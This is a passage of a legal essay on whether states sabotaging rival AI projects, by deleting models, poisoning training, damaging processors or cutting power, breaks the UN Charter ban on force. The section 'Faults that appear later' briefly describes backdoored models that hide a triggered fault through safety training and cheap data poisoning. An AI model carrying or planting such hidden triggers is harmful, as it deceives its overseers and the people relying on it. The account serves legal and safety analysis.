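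On the broadest view, whether an operation is a use of force depends on how serious its consequences are, physical or not. Its supporters say that the meaning of "force" can change over time, and that disruption should count as force once it is significant enough to affect a state's security. France and the Netherlands have not ruled out something like this view. CCDCOE answers that many forms of political and economic pressure also affect a state's security without being force, and that as of 2021 little state practice supported the broader reading.

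Suppose a saboteur deletes every copy of a model that cost a hypothetical billion dollars to train. The financial loss alone would not make this a use of force under current law, which has never treated a large loss as enough. Trade sanctions can cost a country far more, and they don't count as force. There is a good argument for changing the law, though, because blowing up a warehouse containing a billion dollars' worth of goods would plainly be force, and its owner would be no worse off than the developer.

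Stuxnet broke centrifuges, so an expert who counted only physical damage and one who counted any serious disruption could both call it a use of force. The Tallinn experts therefore didn't have to settle that dispute to classify Stuxnet, and their finding supports neither side. Fast16, which falsified the results of calculations, raises the issue much more directly, but no outsider had analysed it when either edition of the manual appeared.

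Whether deleting an AI model counts as a use of force matters most to the United States, which recognises no gap between a use of force and an armed attack. If the US government classified the deletion as a use of force, it would also be claiming a possible right to respond with force. Most other governments could classify it the same way and still deny that right.

### Faults that appear later

A saboteur might corrupt a training run so that the model seems to work but contains a hidden fault. Kurosaki describes models that behave normally until a particular trigger appears and keep the fault through standard safety training. Researchers have shown that an attacker could have poisoned parts of the datasets used to train major models for as little as $60. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* cites research finding that the number of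 poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant, however large the training set is.

Such a model has arguably lost function from the moment of the attack, but as Kurosaki notes, nobody can demonstrate the impairment until the fault appears, perhaps years later. Under the rule that most Western governments prefer, the victim might therefore be unable to prove a violation of sovereignty while it still had time to respond.

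The classification could also change after the attack. If the saboteur knew that the model would help control air traffic, and the fault caused a crash, the operation would probably be a use of force even though it began with a few altered files. Australia's test, which covers indirect consequences that an attacker should have expected, would fit this case well. The test would be much harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because the saboteur might not know who would later use it or for what.

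### Broken processors and a dark city

Damage to processors is the closest of the four cases to what happened at Natanz. The main uncertainty is how much damage would reach the threshold. Help Net Security describes a site in Indiana that runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors, with 32 in a standard cabinet. One cabinet is a smaller share of that site than one centrifuge was of Natanz, so its loss would probably be too minor to reach the threshold. If a saboteur broke 11.5 per cent of the processors, the same share as at Natanz, the site would lose about 54,000, which would be significant destruction on any ordinary reading.

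Such sabotage would still not clearly be an armed attack. It could be done without hurting anyone, and the owner could replace the equipment, though perhaps slowly if chips were scarce. The case for calling it an armed attack would be stronger if the attacker destroyed an entire site or used a missile, which could kill the staff.

Whether an attack on cooling counts as a use of force can depend on luck. The densest racks need liquid cooling, and their processors would overheat without it. If safety systems turned the machines off in time, the site would lose only some working hours, and the attack would look more like the failed training run. If they reacted too late, thousands of processors might burn out. As with Stuxnet's rotors, judging the attack by the damage the saboteur expected would avoid this problem.

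The power cut is the hardest case to classify in advance. The site in Indiana draws an estimated 751 megawatts, and a saboteur who disabled part of the grid to cut its supply could easily cut off other customers too. Those customers might suffer more than the target, because large data centres often have backup generators.

CCDCOE analyses a similar scenario, in which a foreign intelligence service cuts off electricity to tens of thousands of households, some of them for days, without causing physical damage or injuries. CCDCOE doubts that this is a use of force and thinks the lack of destruction counts strongly against classifying it as an armed attack. It also notes that loss of life is foreseeable when hospitals lose power. If patients died in a city-wide blackout, a saboteur could hardly escape responsibility by saying that the data centre was the only target.

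States disagree about whether a severe blackout that does no physical harm can be an armed attack. Schmitt and Pakkam quote Norway's view that an operation which severely disables critical infrastructure may be one, and some of the Tallinn experts agreed. The Dutch government says there is no international consensus on whether an operation qualifies if it causes no deaths or physical damage.

Even if the blackout were an armed attack, the victim might not be able to lawfully respond with force. In CCDCOE's scenario, investigators find the hidden equipment long after the power has returned, when force is no longer necessary to end the attack.

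### When a company owns the data centre

Companies own most of the largest AI projects, but this makes little difference to whether sabotaging them is a use of force, because Article 2(4) protects more than government property. Iran's 2020 declaration, for example, expressly covers privately owned vital infrastructure.

A data centre's location matters more than its ownership in deciding which state can claim self-defence. On 1 March 2026, during the war in the Gulf, Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon is American, but the attacks hit Emirati and Bahraini territory. In Oil Platforms, the International Court of Justice held that an attack on a tanker without an American flag was not in itself an attack on the United States, whoever owned the ship. By analogy, the United States could not claim self-defence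 just because an American company owned a data centre abroad. It could act only in collective self-defence of the host country.

Private ownership matters more for the lesser violations. A commercial laboratory doesn't usually perform an inherently governmental function, so a victim state that relies on the Western view of sovereignty would have to show damage or lost function. Corn and Jensen say the public or private status of data may also affect whether it falls within the matters a state may decide freely, though it has little bearing on coercion.

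The argument that a laboratory is merely a private business gets weaker as governments treat AI as a national asset. Kurosaki points to a British plan that calls computing infrastructure "critical strategic assets" and to an American executive order of June 2026 on defending AI systems as critical infrastructure. But calling infrastructure critical doesn't give it special legal protection. A UN expert group recommended in 2015 that states not damage one another's critical infrastructure, but CCDCOE considers this a voluntary norm and finds no separate binding rule.

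Article 2(4) would apply to a private company's sabotage of a foreign competitor only if a state had instructed, directed or controlled the company. A company that acted on its own initiative might still be committing a crime.

Different rules apply once an armed conflict has begun. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) argues that putting military data and AI models in shared commercial data centres makes those centres more plausible targets. This argument concerns what a state may attack during a war, so it doesn't permit a state to sabotage the same data centre in peacetime.

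### Losses that are only economic

Sabotage could cost an AI developer billions of dollars without being a use of force. The governments that might treat economic harm as force describe much wider damage. Norway cites sabotage of a country's banking system and operations that cause widespread economic effects and destabilisation, and Denmark cites a malfunction in a state's financial system. Ruining one company's model would fall far short of this unless the failure spread through the economy.

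A better argument is that the country has lost a strategic capability and not just money. Kurosaki compares the theft of more than 21 million American personnel records in 2015 with the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The records contained information about the government's capabilities, while the weights are themselves a capability. He is writing about theft and sovereignty, but his argument could also apply to destroying a model. Losing a capability explains why a government would be alarmed, but it doesn't show that the act is force, since states also use export controls to slow a rival's AI development and nobody calls those force.

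A scholar interviewed in the University of Virginia's *Big Data and War* would like states to rule out armed responses to attacks on big data unless the attacks directly injure people or damage property. Under such a norm, a state could not lawfully go to war over a deleted AI model. This might prevent wars, but it might also encourage sabotage, because saboteurs would not risk a lawful military response.

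### No broken promise to enforce

A state may take countermeasures only in response to another state's earlier breach of international law. Iran had obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Security Council resolutions, but no comparable obligation appears to forbid the United States or China from building advanced AI. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, for instance, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law but excludes national defence.

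People who want a ban on developing superintelligence generally describe it as a measure governments have yet to adopt. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) discusses such a ban as possible future regulation and reports that some 68,000 people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers a draft treaty, but neither the draft nor the statement binds any state.

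Without a prior breach by the target, a state cannot justify sabotage as a countermeasure. Corn and Jensen reach much the same result for China, because they think its AI research is in most cases not a prohibited intervention against the United States. They can still conclude that some sabotage is lawful, since sabotage that breaks no rule needs no justification. But that conclusion depends on which view of sovereignty is right. If the African Union's view is right, entering the network is already unlawful, the saboteur has no justification for it, and the victim is entitled to take countermeasures.

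A saboteur could invoke a more general obligation, the duty of states to take reasonable care that activities on their territory don't cause serious harm abroad. A reckless attempt to build an AI that nobody could control might breach this duty. This is probably the best argument that the target state has committed a prior wrong. However, the duty allows states to develop AI if they take reasonable care, and governments have not agreed on what careful development of superintelligence would involve. The argument also fails against a government that has its AI firmly under control and plans to use it to dominate others.

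A saboteur might also say that its rival built the project with stolen models or data, but the theft would be a prior wrong only if it violated international law. The United States would struggle to make this argument because it has not accepted the view of sovereignty that would make the theft unlawful. Kurosaki's main point is that this position, which leaves American spies free to enter foreign networks, also leaves American AI laboratories without clear legal protection.

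A state can plead necessity even if no one has wronged it first. Under the International Law Commission's rules, it may break an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Kurosaki calls the plea narrow and contested. Necessity fits the fear that someone will lose control of a superintelligence better than self-defence does, because an accident is not an attack. But a state can't rely on necessity if it helped to cause the peril, which would be a problem for a government that is itself racing to build superintelligence. In 1997 the International Court accepted that a distant danger could be imminent, but only if the distance didn't make it less certain. Experts disagree too much about superintelligence for a government to meet that test easily. Even if a government did meet it, the usual view is that necessity can't excuse the use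 of force.

A treaty would give states more legal room for sabotage, though less than some of its supporters want. If a member broke a promise not to build superintelligence, an injured member could take countermeasures, which might include spoiling a training run but not breaking processors. *Article XII*, a draft treaty provision from If Anyone Builds It, goes further. It cites Article 51 and states that self-defence may require pre-emptive action to prevent superintelligence. The notes in *An International Agreement* mention narrowly targeted air strikes as a possible last resort.

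Members could perhaps argue that they had consented to such strikes in advance. A state that never joined would not have consented, and the UN Charter prevails over other agreements between UN members. Force against a non-member would still have to be justified as self-defence or authorised by the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

### Is a bid for dominance an act of war?

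Hendrycks and Khoja write that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war" and that sabotage in response can be proportionate self-defence. In the Charter's terms, they must be claiming that the pursuit is an armed attack or that one is imminent.

Building a model is not in itself an attack, any more than building a missile is. Corn and Jensen think it extremely unlikely that China's AI development would count as an imminent armed attack or a use of force. But they were considering China's AI development in general, not the last weeks of a race to superintelligence.

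A harder case would be a government that announces it intends to disarm its rivals, hands its research over to AI systems, and expects to have decisive weapons within weeks. These facts would support a claim of self-defence under the "last window of opportunity" test, because the government's capability is close, its rivals will soon lose their chance to act, and the announcement is evidence of intent. The few governments that accept the test might therefore regard sabotage as self-defence.

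Hendrycks and Khoja would not wait for so much evidence. They argue that a state can't trust a rival not to use superintelligence against it, and that American assurances, for example, would not reassure Russia. They may be right about Russia, but its distrust is not evidence that the United States intends to attack, and the case for Stuxnet as self-defence failed because it lacked the same kind of evidence. The original proposal fairly describes the response as "preventive sabotage", and self-defence doesn't cover it because it is preventive.

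If the United States and China were both racing, the claim would also entitle each to use force in response to the other's bid. Each would then be both attacker and defender, which the law of self-defence can't allow.

Article 2(4) also covers threats, so if it would be illegal for a government to bomb a data centre, it would also be illegal to threaten publicly to bomb it unless the project stops. A warning that the government will sabotage training runs would probably not be a threat of force, but it could be evidence of coercion. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction depends on both kinds of warning.

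Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, offers some support for the complaint behind the proposal. He criticises the rules on force for focusing on how wars begin and are fought while neglecting peacetime preparation, and he thinks AI makes this neglect worse. A rival's preparations may decide a conflict before any attack is imminent. That is a reason to negotiate rules on preparation, but it doesn't create a new exception to the ban on force.

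Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments recognize how dangerous superintelligence is, and they compare this with nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. But secret sabotage of training runs would not change the law any more than Stuxnet did, because the saboteur would not openly claim a right to do it.
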